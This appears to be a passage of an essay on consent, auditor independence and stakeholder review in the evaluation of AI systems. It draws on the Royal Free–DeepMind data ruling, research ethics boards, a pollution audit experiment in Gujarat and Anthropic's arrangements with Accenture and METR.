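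But the hospital had not adequately told patients that it would use their records to test the app. Someone treated years earlier for a broken wrist could have been among the 1.6 million. The campaign group medConfidential complained to two watchdogs in June 2016, as it recounts in *Google DeepMind deal with the Royal Free Hospital broke the law* (2017). In February 2017 one of them, the National Data Guardian, said the copying of records to develop Streams had an "inappropriate legal basis".

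The other watchdog, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), enforces data protection law. It ruled on 3 July 2017 that the trust had failed to comply with the Data Protection Act, and announced the decision in *Royal Free* (2017). Digital Health lists four principles that the trust breached. They require an organisation to process data fairly and lawfully, to use no more than it needs, to respect people's rights over their data, and to have proper controls, including an adequate contract with any company that processes the data for it. So the ICO apparently objected to the contract as well as to the missing notice.

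The ICO was also not persuaded that disclosing 1.6 million records was "necessary and proportionate" for testing the app. According to a press summary from the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, the hospital assessed the privacy implications only after it had sent the records.

The ICO ruled against the hospital. Under data protection law, the hospital was the controller, which decides how data are used, and DeepMind was a processor acting on its behalf, as A&O Shearman's *ICO investigation into the Royal Free's use of patient data* (2017) explains. The law firm notes that the ICO imposed no fine, and doubts that the failures met the legal test for one, which required a likelihood of substantial damage or distress. The hospital could keep using the data for Streams but had to sign an undertaking to fix the problems. This included establishing a proper legal basis for future processing,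 according to the ICO's follow-up, *Royal Free NHS Foundation Trust update, July 2019* (2019). Digital Health reported in 2017 that the affair had not stopped DeepMind from signing up other hospital trusts.

The ICO's finding concerned patients' data and is not evidence that a wrong alert injured anybody. Nor does it mean that every patient must sign a form before a hospital tests software. The hospital could have given patients proper notice, used fewer records and assessed the privacy risks first. An agreement between the two organisations could not replace these steps, even though the hospital was supposed to act in its patients' interests.

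### Why consent can justify a risk

A surgeon may operate on a patient who has agreed to it, but the same operation without consent would be an assault, even if it went well. Consent matters partly because people have authority over their own bodies and lives, and partly because they usually know best which benefits are worth which risks.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Risk* (2007) argues that an ethics of risk must distinguish risks people take voluntarily from risks others impose on them, and must ask whether people accept the imposed risks. A calculation of probabilities and harms misses this difference. The difference matters for technology because, as Shrader-Frechette (1998) notes in *Risk*, people tend to choose individual risks, such as a fatty diet, while societal risks, such as a nearby gas plant, tend to be imposed on them.

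A rule that nobody may expose you to a risk without your permission is hard to apply to small risks. The philosopher Robert Nozick asked in 1974 how small the probability of a harm must be before imposing that risk no longer violates a person's rights. If any increase in risk counts, nobody may drive through a town without the permission of everyone who lives there. A threshold would avoid this, but someone would have to justify where it is set, which is awkward for a theory of rights under which stealing even a penny is a violation.

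Requiring everyone's actual consent gives each person a veto. Suppose a hospital serves 100,000 people, and each is 99.99% likely to accept the triage assistant. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them accept is 0.9999^100,000, or about one in 22,000. The hospital would almost certainly have to abandon a tool that nearly everyone would accept. Unanimous consent would be practically impossible for a frontier model that millions of people use and that could also harm people who don't use it.

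Medicine can rely on individual consent because a patient who refuses a drug usually avoids its risks, and others can still take it. But many technological risks are collective. Van de Poel (2015), in *An Ethical Framework for Evaluating Experimental Technology*, contrasts nanoparticles in sunscreen, which mostly affect the person wearing it, with a nuclear meltdown, which affects everyone nearby whatever they chose. He argues that introducing a new technology amounts to an experiment on society, because its effects become clear only in use. This also makes informed consent difficult, because the information a rational person would want may not exist yet.

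If a hospital instead ignored consent and only compared total benefits with total harms, it could make choices that most people would find unfair. Suppose it had to give either one person a 90% chance of death or each of 100 people a 1% chance. The expected number of deaths is 0.9 in the first case and 1 in the second, so the hospital would choose the first, even though that puts all the risk on one person.

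The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests a middle position, drawing on the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson. Each person has a right not to have others expose her to risk, but that right can sometimes be overridden, and it is hard to say when. One answer is that a risk can be acceptable if it belongs to an equitable system of risk-taking that works to the advantage of the person who bears it. For example, you may drive past my house because I may drive past yours.

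The triage assistant could well pass this test, because a patient who risks a missed heart attack may also benefit if the assistant helps nurses spot urgent cases sooner. The test is harder to pass for a model that could help someone build a biological weapon, because people who never use the model would share the danger and might get little in return.

### What could replace individual consent

*Notice with a right to opt out* is the easiest substitute for consent. The hospital could put up a sign saying that it uses an AI assistant and that patients may ask for a nurse to assess them without it. This respects people who object without letting one objector block the assistant's use for everyone else. But a patient who arrives unconscious can't read a sign, and a frightened one may not dare to ask for special treatment. If the assistant also reorders the waiting list, patients can't fully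 opt out, because its decisions about others affect how long they wait.

Online services often treat a user's acceptance of their terms as permission for much more. *Staking out the unclear ethical terrain of online social experiments* recounts the dispute over a Facebook experiment on the News Feed, in which critics asked whether accepting the terms of service amounted to informed consent. It is hard to see how it could when people don't know there is an experiment. Notice is meaningful only if patients understand it and have a real alternative.

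*Representation* works better for collective risks. The engineering ethicists Martin and Schinzinger proposed that a group could consent on behalf of many people with similar interests, concerns and exposure to a risk, if the relevant information was widely available. Van de Poel asks whether the group would have to be unanimous. If so, each member of the group would still have a veto. If a majority is enough, he doubts that the result is still informed consent, though it may be a legitimate way of respecting people's autonomy.

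Representatives also have to share the risk they accept. A panel of articulate heart patients might overlook the danger to someone who describes her chest pain in a second language. However the panel is chosen, patients' interests will not all be the same.

*Hypothetical consent* doesn't require asking anyone. It justifies a risk if people would agree to it under suitable conditions, usually without knowing which position in society they would occupy. Whether they would agree depends on how we imagine them choosing. Suppose nurses working alone miss three in 1,000 life-threatening cases. With the assistant, the rate falls to one in 1,000 for 90% of patients but rises to six in 1,000 for the other 10%. The average rate falls to 1.5 in 1,000.

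The economist John Harsanyi imagined choosers who know they are equally likely to be anyone. They would accept the assistant, because their own chance of being missed would halve. John Rawls imagined choosers who know nothing about their chances and therefore make the worst position as good as possible. They would reject the assistant, because misses among the worst-off patients would rise from three in 1,000 to six. Both men wrote about whole social orders, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy expresses doubt that their thought experiments help much with particular risks in existing societies. The thought experiments can still expose an unfair distribution, but they don't show that a hospital's patients have agreed to it.

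*Compensation* is easier to verify, because the vendor either pays or doesn't. A vendor that expects to pay for missed heart attacks also has a reason to prevent them, which is why the liability shield in the first draft of California's SB 813 was worrying. But promising to pay for harm doesn't give a vendor permission to cause it, just as insuring a car doesn't give the driver a right to hit people. Money can replace lost wages fairly well but can't bring back a dead patient. Van de Poel therefore asks that harm be reversible where possible and compensated where it is not.

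*Democratic authorisation* is van de Poel's main replacement for individual consent. A "democratically legitimized" body, such as a parliament or an agency answerable to one, approves the experiment on everyone's behalf. It can decide a question that individuals can't decide separately, and voters can eventually replace the people who decided badly. The EU's high-risk rules have some authority of this kind, because elected legislators decided that a triage assistant needs certain protections, though they never looked at any particular assistant.

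The majority may still sacrifice a minority. To prevent this, van de Poel adds that the people affected should be able to influence the experiment and withdraw from it. Vulnerable people should get extra protection, be left out or particularly benefit, and hazards and benefits should be distributed fairly. A legislature also has no authority from people abroad, so California's can't consent for a patient in Kenya whose hospital depends on a Californian model.

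Several of these substitutes together can be adequate, at least for the triage assistant, though none is adequate alone. A public authority could set the rules, and patients' representatives could help decide how many missed heart attacks are tolerable. The hospital could tell patients about the assistant and offer triage without it, and an injured patient could still sue.

Some of the 16 conditions in Van de Poel's framework make the missing information less of a problem. They include monitoring, scaling up deliberately and being able to stop. If the hospital starts with one department and counts the misses, it asks patients to accept a smaller unknown risk at first and can tell later patients more about the risk.

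### Research ethics boards

Medical research already combines independent review with individual consent. In the United States, most research on human subjects needs approval before it begins from an institutional review board, a panel of at least five people that includes scientists and non-scientists. The board can reject a study or require changes, and it checks that the consent form explains the risks. Each volunteer then decides whether to join and can usually leave later.

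Requiring both a review board's approval and the volunteer's consent protects people in two ways. The board can stop a study that nobody should be invited to join, since a volunteer can't easily judge its design, and the volunteer can still refuse a study that the board considers reasonable. Congress required these boards in 1974, after news of the Tuskegee study. Government researchers there had followed Black men with syphilis without offering them penicillin, in effect deciding for them.

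A board's approval can't make up for information that volunteers never receive. The New York Times' *How private equity oversees the ethics of drug research* describes a trial approved by Advarra, a commercial board company. Genetic tests had shown that 274 volunteers were predisposed to brain injuries if they took the drug, but the protocol said they would not be told their results. Two high-risk volunteers died and more than 100 others had brain bleeding or swelling. Advarra replied that ethics panels outside the United States had also approved the protocol. That may be a fair defence of Advarra compared with other boards, but the volunteers had still decided to take part without knowing they were at higher risk.

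Most boards belong to universities and rely largely on volunteers. But GAO's *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a report by Congress's audit office, found that boards unaffiliated with the institutions that conduct or sponsor research increased their share of certain drug research from 25% in 2012 to 48% in 2021. The pandemic may have exaggerated the later figures, because it disrupted research at universities and hospitals. Two companies backed by private equity, WCG and Advarra, accounted for about 92% of the unaffiliated boards' share in 2021.

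These boards charge for their reviews and compete on speed. Two of them told GAO that final approval took about three weeks, while two affiliated boards reported about 18 weeks. Four boards is a small sample, and faster review is not necessarily worse, since unpaid professors may take a long time to schedule a meeting. But sponsors can choose which board to use. Staff interviewed for *Members of the Same Club* said quick reviews could attract more drug company work, and some were wary of "IRB shopping", in which researchers look for a convenient board.

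In late 2019 the parent company of Novo Nordisk, the maker of Ozempic, invested in WCG, which reviews the ethics of clinical trials, and two of the parent's officials joined WCG's corporate board. WCG reviewed 17 Novo trials in about the seven years before the investment and at least 46 in the six years after it, according to The New York Times. Novo was also testing many new uses for its main drug, so the increase alone doesn't show that the investment won WCG the work, and it isn't evidence of how good or bad the reviews were. WCG says its commercial interests are separate from its ethics reviews.

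There is an old dispute over whether sponsor-paid boards protect people less well. In a 2006 debate, *Should Society Allow Research Ethics Boards to Be Run As For-Profit Enterprises?*, the bioethicist Ezekiel Emanuel argued that no data linked a board's profit status to its quality. Lestou, Ondrusek and Blajchman (2006), in *Research Ethics Boards*, defended their own commercial board in Canada, where the owners have no vote and outside members are paid for their time whatever they decide. Lemmens and Elliott (2006), in a reply also titled *Research Ethics Boards*, answered that one well-run board doesn't remove the conflict of interest, especially when a sponsor can shop around for a board.

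In another letter called *Research Ethics Boards*, Shamoo and Woeckner (2006) thought there were no data on the quality of either kind of board. They also corrected Emanuel's claim that federal regulators had called on one commercial board to re-review other institutions' research.

Little of the missing data has been collected since. GAO found that the two federal agencies in charge inspect relatively few of the roughly 2,300 boards, and that they inspect for compliance with regulations. Neither agency had assessed how well the boards protect people. The bioethicist Robert Klitzman tried to study how boards make decisions, but none of the large for-profit boards agreed to take part, according to Relias Media's *More Research Needed Into How IRBs Operate and Make Decisions*. The US health department has since convened experts on four possible ways to measure effectiveness, including the experience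 of study participants, and published a summary. In July 2026, the philanthropy Arnold Ventures was still calling for performance standards in *Institutional Review Board (IRB) Accountability and Oversight*.

There is some direct evidence that independent boards fail. In 2009 GAO reported that one of three independent boards it contacted had approved a fictitious study of a made-up medical device. That board later closed. Affiliated boards have conflicts too. GAO cites a 2015 survey of board members at academic institutions, which found that a quarter of those with conflicts of interest had voted on a study involving such a conflict.

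The evidence therefore gives reason to worry about sponsor-paid boards, but it does not show that they do worse than university boards. Certifiers of AI deployments could avoid this gap in the evidence by measuring outcomes from the start. If hospitals recorded how many heart attacks each certified assistant missed in use, people could compare certifiers within a few years.

Ethics boards are also a limited model because their rules cover research. If the hospital group ran a formal study of its triage assistant, a board would probably review it and might require consent. If the hospital just bought the assistant and used it, patients might face the same uncertainty without the review or the consent requirement. Van de Poel argues that new technology is a social experiment, which is a good reason to doubt that the distinction between research and ordinary use should matter so much.

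### Testing without the developer's permission

Affected people and their representatives don't always have to wait for consent to access a model. A researcher with an ordinary account can test a public model for dangerous answers and publish what she finds. A patients' group could pay a laboratory to do this with the model behind a triage assistant.

Testing a safeguard often means trying to break it, which a developer's usage policy may forbid. A researcher who tries anyway could lose her account or face legal action. This gives the developer some control over research it never agreed to, and the researcher may avoid the tests that would embarrass the developer most.

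*A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (2024) asked AI companies to make two voluntary commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would protect good-faith, public-interest research from legal action if the researchers followed established practices for disclosing security flaws. Under a technical safe harbour, the company would not close researchers' accounts for doing such research. The idea comes from computer security, where companies have long published rules under which outsiders may look for weaknesses.

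The proposal's most important condition is that what counts as good faith must not be decided "at the sole discretion" of the company, as it was under Meta's and Anthropic's policies at the time. Otherwise a researcher would learn whether she had protection only after the company had read her findings. Companies have a legitimate concern that someone stealing data could claim to be a researcher. An outside arbiter with published rules could deal with that better than either side could.

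By late 2026, the EU's voluntary code of practice included promises on retaliation and free access, which gave researchers part of what was in the proposal. In their open letter on evaluation terms, the researchers still ask for protection from retaliation.

Under a safe harbour, the company consents in advance to access and publication by anyone who follows the rules. This would help patients learn about a risk, but they would still need some other way to accept or refuse it.

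### The three consents in the hospital

In the table, the vendor controls access to the triage assistant and the developer controls access to the underlying model. The entries describe what each arrangement provides by default. A hospital can add notice and an opt-out to any arrangement, and a law can replace the companies' permission with a duty to cooperate.

| Arrangement | Access consent | Publication consent | Affected-party consent |
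|---|---|---|---|
| Self-certification | Not needed, because the vendor reviews its own assistant | Not needed, because the vendor decides what to say about itself | None; patients may not know that the assistant exists |
| Bilateral terms | The vendor lets the hospital group or an evaluator test the assistant; testing inside the model developer needs its permission too | The contract decides whether the hospital or evaluator can publish the miss rate | None; the hospital may try to protect patients, but they have not agreed to anything |
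| Independent review | The vendor and developer still have to agree, unless a law compels them, as EU law compels a vendor that needs a notified body's certificate | The reviewer can announce its decision if the terms or the law allow it, but much of the evidence may stay confidential | None from the review itself; a law that requires the review adds indirect democratic authorisation |
| Multi-stakeholder review | Still needed, because patients' representatives can't open the vendor's files without permission or a legal power | The body can make publication of the miss rate a condition of its certificate | Partial; representatives help decide how many missed heart attacks are tolerable, but an individual patient can refuse only if the hospital offers triage without the assistant |

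## Does it matter who chooses and pays the reviewer?

Many reviewers of AI systems are hired by the companies they review. California's IVOs will be able to charge those companies a market rate. In Europe, a notified body can keep a triage assistant off the market, but the vendor chooses which notified body to hire and pays its fees. Even with full access and a right to publish, a reviewer in this position may have a reason to be lenient, because a client that gets an unfavorable review may hire someone else next time.

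### A simple model of the conflict

Suppose a certifier tests a triage assistant and finds that it misses too many heart attacks. The certifier can refuse the certificate or issue it anyway. Four quantities determine which choice pays better:

- *d* is the chance that an honest refusal costs the certifier the client.
- *F* is the future fees the certifier would then lose.
- *q* is the chance that someone exposes a false certificate.
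- *L* is what the certifier loses if that happens, through damages, fines or other clients leaving.

On average, an honest refusal costs the certifier *dF* and a false certificate costs it *qL*. The certifier therefore gains from passing an unsafe client when

*dF* > *qL*

Here is an example with invented numbers. The vendor would pay $200,000 a year for the next five years, so *F* is $1 million, and it has a 60% chance of leaving after a refusal. If the certifier passes the assistant, it has a 5% chance of being exposed, which would cost it $5 million. Refusing costs the certifier $600,000 on average and passing costs $250,000, so it is $350,000 better off passing the assistant. The chance of exposure would have to exceed 12% for an honest refusal to cost less than passing.

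The model leaves out conscience, which keeps many people honest when cheating would be profitable. It also assumes that the certifier knows it is cheating. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) cites research by Max Bazerman and others suggesting that auditors deeply involved in a client's interests find it psychologically impossible to stay impartial. Such an auditor might sincerely decide that a borderline result is good enough.

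The model also covers only the mistake of approving unsafe assistants. A certifier that is very afraid of exposure may refuse safe assistants too, and patients would lose whatever benefit those assistants offered.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The best evidence on this conflict comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where Duflo and her colleagues ran a two-year field experiment with the state's pollution regulator. Since 1996, many highly polluting plants there have had to submit a yearly audit. The plant hires and pays the auditor, who is supposed to visit three times a year and measure pollutants in the plant's air and wastewater.

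Textile plants were the most common kind in the sample, and a proper audit of one cost an estimated 40,000 rupees to carry out. The average reported price was about 24,000 rupees, and people in the industry said a report could cost as little as 10,000 (about $200). At these prices, many auditors were presumably not taking all the measurements.

The sample was 473 plants in the regions around Ahmedabad and Surat, the state's two largest cities. The researchers put 233 of them, chosen at random, under a new system that differed from the old one in four ways:

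1. The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random, and the plant had to use that auditor.
2. A central pool paid the auditor a flat fee of 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work and usually leave a modest profit.
3. Staff from independent engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat 20% of the readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
4. In the second year, auditors' pay depended on how closely their readings matched the repeated ones. The least accurate quarter got 35,000 rupees per audit and the most accurate half got 52,500.

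In the model's terms, random assignment lowers *d*, because the plant can't dismiss an auditor it dislikes. The repeat visits raise *q* and the accuracy bonus raises *L*. The flat fee from the pool stops a plant from paying extra for a good result.

The colleges also repeated readings at some plants under the old system so the researchers could check the auditors' reports. For suspended particulate matter, an air pollutant, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit, but the colleges found that 59% did. Auditors reported 73% of plants in a narrow band just below the limit, while the colleges found only 19% there. Across all pollutants, about 29% of the auditors' readings falsely showed a plant within the limit.

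Under the new system, false reports of compliance fell by about 80%, though auditors still reported suspiciously many plants as just below the limit. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and they reported more honestly under the new one, so the reform did more than attract honest auditors.

Plants under the new system also polluted less. About six months after the last audit, their average pollution was 0.21 standard deviations lower than at the other plants (a standard deviation measures how widely the readings vary). J-PAL, a research network to which all four economists belong, reports the drop as 28% in *Strengthening third-party audits to reduce pollution*.

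This result is less solid than the one on honesty. It came mostly from water pollution, and a few extremely dirty plants influenced it heavily. When the researchers capped the top 1% of readings, the estimated drop shrank to 0.11. The share of readings within the limit hardly changed. The dirtiest plants cleaned up the most, probably because the regulator saved its harshest penalties for them. It threatened closure or cut off utilities in more than 70% of cases where a reading was over ten times the limit, but in under 10% of cases where it was less than one and a half times the limit.

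In January 2015 the regulator adopted random assignment and double-checking, according to 3ie, a nonprofit that supported the study. Software now picks the auditor, so neither the regulator nor the auditors have any say in who audits whom. J-PAL's account gives no results for the statewide version.

### Which part of the reform worked?

The researchers introduced the four changes together, so the experiment can't show which of them made the difference. They had too few plants to test each change separately, and they expected some to fail alone. Paying auditors from a pool does little if plants can still choose a lenient one. Random assignment also does little if the fee doesn't cover the cost of taking measurements. Without checks, an auditor could pocket a higher fee or share it with the plant.

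Some evidence suggests that the bonus helped on its own. When it began in the second year, auditors' reported pollution readings at plants under the new system jumped by about 0.26 standard deviations relative to the other plants. The researchers think the bonus caused this, but they hadn't randomised its timing, so something else that changed that season could have contributed.

The old system also gives evidence that rotation and accreditation fail without checks. It already limited an audit firm to three years in a row at the same plant. Audit teams needed recertification every two years, and the regulator could strike off auditors who filed false reports. Auditors still filed false readings on a large scale, most likely because hardly anyone checked, and even a very large *L* doesn't deter anyone when *q* is close to zero. The regulator considered the reports useless for enforcement and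 reviewed them mostly as a formality.

### How far does Gujarat transfer to AI?

The experiment applies fairly well to the triage assistant. A second laboratory could rerun a fifth of the heart attack cases and compare its miss rate with the first laboratory's. If the first laboratory had invented its results, the two rates would probably differ.

Two honest evaluators can disagree about the same test of a frontier model, as Anthropic and the UK AI Security Institute did in October. A bonus for matching the checker would give evaluators a reason to guess what the checker thinks. Spot checks work best on simpler facts, such as whether the evaluator ran the tests it reported and whether the transcripts support its summary.

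Random assignment also needs enough reviewers to choose from. In the Gujarat study, 42 audit firms worked on the sample plants in the first year, but few organisations can assess a frontier developer in depth. New reviewers need time to learn how a developer works. Duflo and colleagues suggest that assignments of more than a year may be better where an auditor has to invest in understanding a client.

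The biggest difference is the power that Gujarat's regulator had over the plants. A plant that filed no audit risked closure, although about 30% of the sample filed none in a typical year. The regulator had also cut off the utilities of about a tenth of the audited plants in the year before the experiment, so plants had a strong reason to respond to honest reports. A frontier developer in a voluntary scheme can turn down a reviewer and usually decides for itself what to do about a finding. 3ie attributes Gujarat's later adoption of the reform to unusual local conditions, including court supervision of pollution control and wide agreement, even among auditors and industry, that the old audits weren't working.

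Many auditors in Gujarat were inventing numbers, and there is no evidence that AI evaluators do anything like that, so the 80% fall in false reports doesn't show how much AI evaluation would improve. The effect would probably be in the same direction, because the same conflict of interest appears in other markets. Duflo and colleagues cite a comparison of two agencies' credit ratings for the same companies. One agency was paid by the companies it rated and the other by investors. The ratings differed more when the company-paid agency plausibly had more business at stake, as the model predicts when *F* grows.

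### Accenture inside Anthropic

Anthropic made the most disputed choice of reviewer in 2026 when it named the consulting firm Accenture as its first embedded evaluator on 18 September. According to Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026), Accenture's AI business, Faculty, is in charge of red teaming, alignment assessments and tests of safeguards. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years in building capacity for such work. Separately from that investment, Anthropic pays Accenture directly for the evaluations.

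Accenture was already a close business partner. Anthropic (2025) had announced the previous December that the two were forming a joint business group and that about 30,000 Accenture staff would be trained on Claude, Anthropic's family of models. According to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, Accenture also has the largest deployment of Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code. In ISO/IEC's terms, such a large user of the product looks more like a second party than a third party. Stanford CRFM's *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting* (2025) uses "second-party" for contracted evaluators in general and "third-party" only for researchers without such contracts.

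On the day of the announcement, more than 100 AI researchers, including Geoffrey Hinton, published a letter asking for embedded evaluators to be "meaningfully independent". According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic picks Accenture for in-house AI safety evaluation*, they set three minimum conditions for an evaluator:

- No frontier AI company owns or governs it.
- It has no other significant commercial business with such companies.
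- It accepts no payment or other reward that depends on its findings.

Accenture plainly fails the second condition. Nothing reported about the deal suggests that it fails the others.

The second condition matters because *F* includes everything the reviewer could lose, and the fee for the review may be a small part of that. Suppose the certifier in the earlier example also had $50 million of other business with the vendor and would lose an average of 2% of it by refusing. That would raise the average cost of refusing by $1 million, to $1.6 million. Even if the certifier charged nothing for the review, it would still have a strong reason to pass the assistant. These numbers are also invented and are not estimates for Accenture.

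The best argument for Accenture is that a large firm has a reputation to protect with thousands of other clients, so its *L* is also large. Duflo and colleagues accept that reputation can produce better audits when a few big firms dominate a market, but they add that recent American history suggests reputation isn't enough to keep reports reliable without regulatory oversight. The risk to its reputation also deters a firm only if somebody is likely to discover its mistakes.

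Anthropic said in its announcement that there was no settled way to pay for independent evaluation, and that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources. It chose to pay Accenture directly in the meantime because the work was important and urgent. According to The Tribune's *Anthropic partners with Accenture on embedded evaluation*, Anthropic had proposed the same long-term solution in its June policy framework, where it also asked governments to require frontier developers to engage external evaluators (Anthropic, 2026).

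Anthropic gave other reasons for the arrangement, including its view that Accenture's knowledge of how businesses use AI will help in testing models. Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic, ACN To Invest $1B Each In Frontier AI Evaluation* reports that Accenture can also work for other developers, and that Anthropic planned to add other evaluators, some of them using their own money. Having several evaluators could be a safeguard if they examine the same question, because a lenient report would stand out beside a stricter one, but this comparison isn't possible if each evaluator covers a different topic.

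Anthropic deserves credit for admitting the weakness, but its preferred remedy would solve only part of the problem. If a government fund paid for Accenture's evaluations, the joint business group would still exist, and Anthropic would still have picked the evaluator.

A month later, Anthropic published its own test of independence in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Under this test, evaluators should hold no equity in the developer and should not depend on it financially or operationally. This is easier to pass than the letter's test, since a huge consultancy can do a lot of business with Anthropic without depending on it. The letter's test is better, because a firm that could survive without a client may still badly want to keep that client's business.

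### METR's refusal of payment

METR has almost the opposite arrangement. It takes no funding from AI companies or their executives, and in September Anthropic was discussing a pilot in which METR would use its own funds. As far as published reports show, METR meets all three of the letter's conditions.

Critics have questioned METR's independence anyway. David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, pointed to its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff, The Straits Times reported. Refusing a company's money doesn't remove this kind of conflict. An evaluator who used to work with the people she is assessing, or who shares their donors, may give them the benefit of the doubt without noticing.

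METR's public criticism of Anthropic's August risk report is some evidence that METR is independent, since a captured evaluator would have had little reason to make it. A determined sceptic could reply that METR disputed the details and accepted the conclusion that mattered commercially. To settle this, someone outside both organisations' circles would need to repeat part of METR's work, and the redactions make that difficult.

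METR still depends on Anthropic for access, which is part of *F* in the model. An unpaid evaluator with no other access to frontier models could have more to lose from a bad relationship with the developer than a consultancy with plenty of other work.

Working unpaid doesn't guarantee a reviewer editorial control. According to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*, METR had an unpaid agreement to assess whether Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 could speed up AI research, but Anthropic could review and edit the summary. METR approved the final text.

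A ban on personal ties between reviewers and developers would probably do more harm than good at the moment, because few people understand frontier models well and many of them have worked together. A narrower rule would be more practical. For example, METR could disclose such ties and keep anyone who recently worked at Anthropic off the team assessing the company, much as California's AB 1405 will require of registered auditors.

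### Comparing the reforms

The table applies each reform separately to the invented certifier. The certifier gains from honesty when it would lose more by issuing a false certificate than by refusing to certify.

| Reform | Change in the model | Average cost of refusing | Average cost of a false certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | None | $600,000 | $250,000 |
| Random assignment | *d* falls from 60% to 5% | $50,000 | $250,000 |
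| Pooled funds, but the client still chooses | None | $600,000 | $250,000 |
| Rotation, with two years left to serve | *F* falls from $1 million to $400,000 | $240,000 | $250,000 |
| Spot checks on 20% of certificates | *q* rises from 5% to 24% | $600,000 | $1.2 million |
| Liability | *L* rises from $5 million to $15 million | $600,000 | $750,000 |
| Accreditation that the certifier can lose | *L* rises from $5 million to $13 million | $600,000 | $650,000 |

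*Random assignment* is the most direct way to stop a client from shopping for a lenient reviewer. It requires someone with the authority to assign reviewers, and enough competent reviewers to choose from. A health regulator could pick a reviewer for the triage assistant at random from a list of laboratories. For frontier models the list would be short, and the developer could reasonably worry about its secrets if the reviewer assigned might work for a rival.

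*Pooled funds* help mainly when reviewers are also assigned. A pool can also pay for work that no developer wants to fund, such as a second review after a bad incident. But if the developers who pay into the pool also decide who gets the money, they could together cut off a strict reviewer's funding. A government fund avoids that problem, though a government that wants its AI industry to grow quickly may not want strict reviewers either.

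*Rotation* is barely enough to remove the reviewer's incentive to be lenient in the example, even without counting the other clients a reputation for leniency might attract. It also loses what the reviewer has learned about the developer. Three former chairmen of the US securities regulator testified in favour of compulsory rotation for company auditors around the time of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, but Congress left it out of the Act. If the reviewing organisation replaces only some of its team each year, it keeps much of its knowledge, but it also keeps the client and so still has a reason to please them.

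*Spot checks* raise the cost of cheating the most in the example, but the table assumes that a check always exposes a false certificate. If checks expose only a third of false certificates, *q* rises to about 11% and the certifier is still better off cheating. The checker therefore needs good access and a repeatable test. The developer would have to keep the exact version of the model that the first reviewer tested, along with the records.

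*Liability* gives reviewers a reason to be careful even when no one is checking their work, provided that injured people can later trace the harm to a bad review. A patient whose heart attack was missed might be able to do this, but it would be much harder after a cyberattack that several models could have helped with. The threat of losing $15 million would also weigh less on METR than on Accenture, because a small nonprofit doesn't have that much to lose. Some reviewers would buy insurance, while others might stop reviewing the riskiest systems.

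*Accreditation* is useful if the accrediting body inspects the reviewer's work and withdraws its approval when the work is poor. Otherwise it resembles Gujarat's old system. Desai argues for independent quality review as well as accreditation, and wants assessors to disclose commercial relationships before they start. Her firm would benefit from accreditation rules, but quality review is still a good idea because it raises the chance that someone notices a bad report. The accrediting body should also leave room for new reviewers. Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, has warned against letting a handful of organisations control the oversight of AI.

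Spot checks and random assignment, both paid for from pooled funds, look the most promising. Developers could try this on a small scale without waiting for a law by paying into a common fund, letting an outside panel choose among qualified evaluators, and having a second evaluator repeat a fifth of the work. Researchers have already proposed something similar for access. In a 2024 letter, described in DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024), they asked companies to let independent reviewers handle researchers' applications, partly so that companies would not select their own evaluators.

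Under a voluntary scheme, a developer that disliked its assigned evaluator's findings could still leave and withdraw its funding. The evaluators and the panel would know this, so part of *d* would return. Developers could reduce the problem by committing their money several years in advance, but only a legal duty to take part would remove it.

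## What does review by several stakeholders add?

If AI companies fill every seat on a panel that assigns evaluators to AI developers, they can avoid strict evaluators. Patients, nurses and other affected groups could also have seats, but what they add depends on what the panel lets them do.

### Writing the standard, giving evidence and voting

Stakeholders can help write the standard before anyone tests a system, give evidence while a reviewer examines it, or vote on whether it gets a certificate. A body can offer any one of these roles without the others.

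Writing the standard matters most when the evidence can't settle what is acceptable. Suppose an emergency department sees 10,000 patients a month, of whom 500 have life-threatening conditions, and the vendor can make the triage assistant more or less cautious. The cautious setting misses one in 1,000 emergencies and wrongly rates 30% of the other patients as urgent. The selective setting misses three in 1,000 and wrongly rates 10% as urgent. On average, the cautious setting prevents one missed emergency a month but causes 1,900 extra false alarms.

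A laboratory can measure all of this without learning which setting is better. Nurses may know that so many false alarms would delay urgent patients, and patients may have strong views about how long they would wait to avoid a missed emergency. If an auditor picks the limit alone, its choice can look like a technical finding. When several groups argue about the limit in public, people who disagree with the choice can see the reasons for it and ask for a change.

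Stakeholders' evidence helps a reviewer find harms it hadn't thought to test for. A night nurse might report that nobody has time to override the assistant when only two staff are on duty. A diabetes charity might point out that some people with diabetes have heart attacks with little or no chest pain. The reviewer can check the first claim against the hospital's records and add test cases for the second. The nurse and the charity don't need a vote to contribute this evidence, but the reviewer should have to publish how it dealt with what they said.

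A vote on the certificate itself is harder to justify. If the limit is one missed emergency in 1,000 and the laboratory finds three, no vote can make the assistant meet the limit. It would also be unfair to the vendor for a panel to refuse a certificate to an assistant that had met every condition. A vote makes more sense when the standard leaves room for judgement or a review finds a risk the standard doesn't cover.

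The main argument for giving stakeholders a vote is legitimacy. People have more reason to accept a decision that goes against them if their representatives helped make it, though this is not the same as each patient's consent. A decision can have much of that legitimacy if stakeholders vote on the limit before anyone knows the test results and an auditor then applies it.

### Seats, votes, vetoes and money

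A seat may give a group very little power. For example, if a body that writes standards for triage software had 60 vendors, 12 hospitals and six patients' groups as members, each with one vote, the vendors would have 77% of the votes and could ignore everyone else.

The body could instead divide its members into three chambers, each with a third of the total vote. A patients' group's vote would then count ten times as much as a vendor's. But if a standard needed two-thirds of the total, the vendors and hospitals could still pass it without the support of any patients' group, provided they all agreed. Requiring a majority in each chamber would prevent this, but it would also let three of the six patients' groups block a standard that everybody else wanted.

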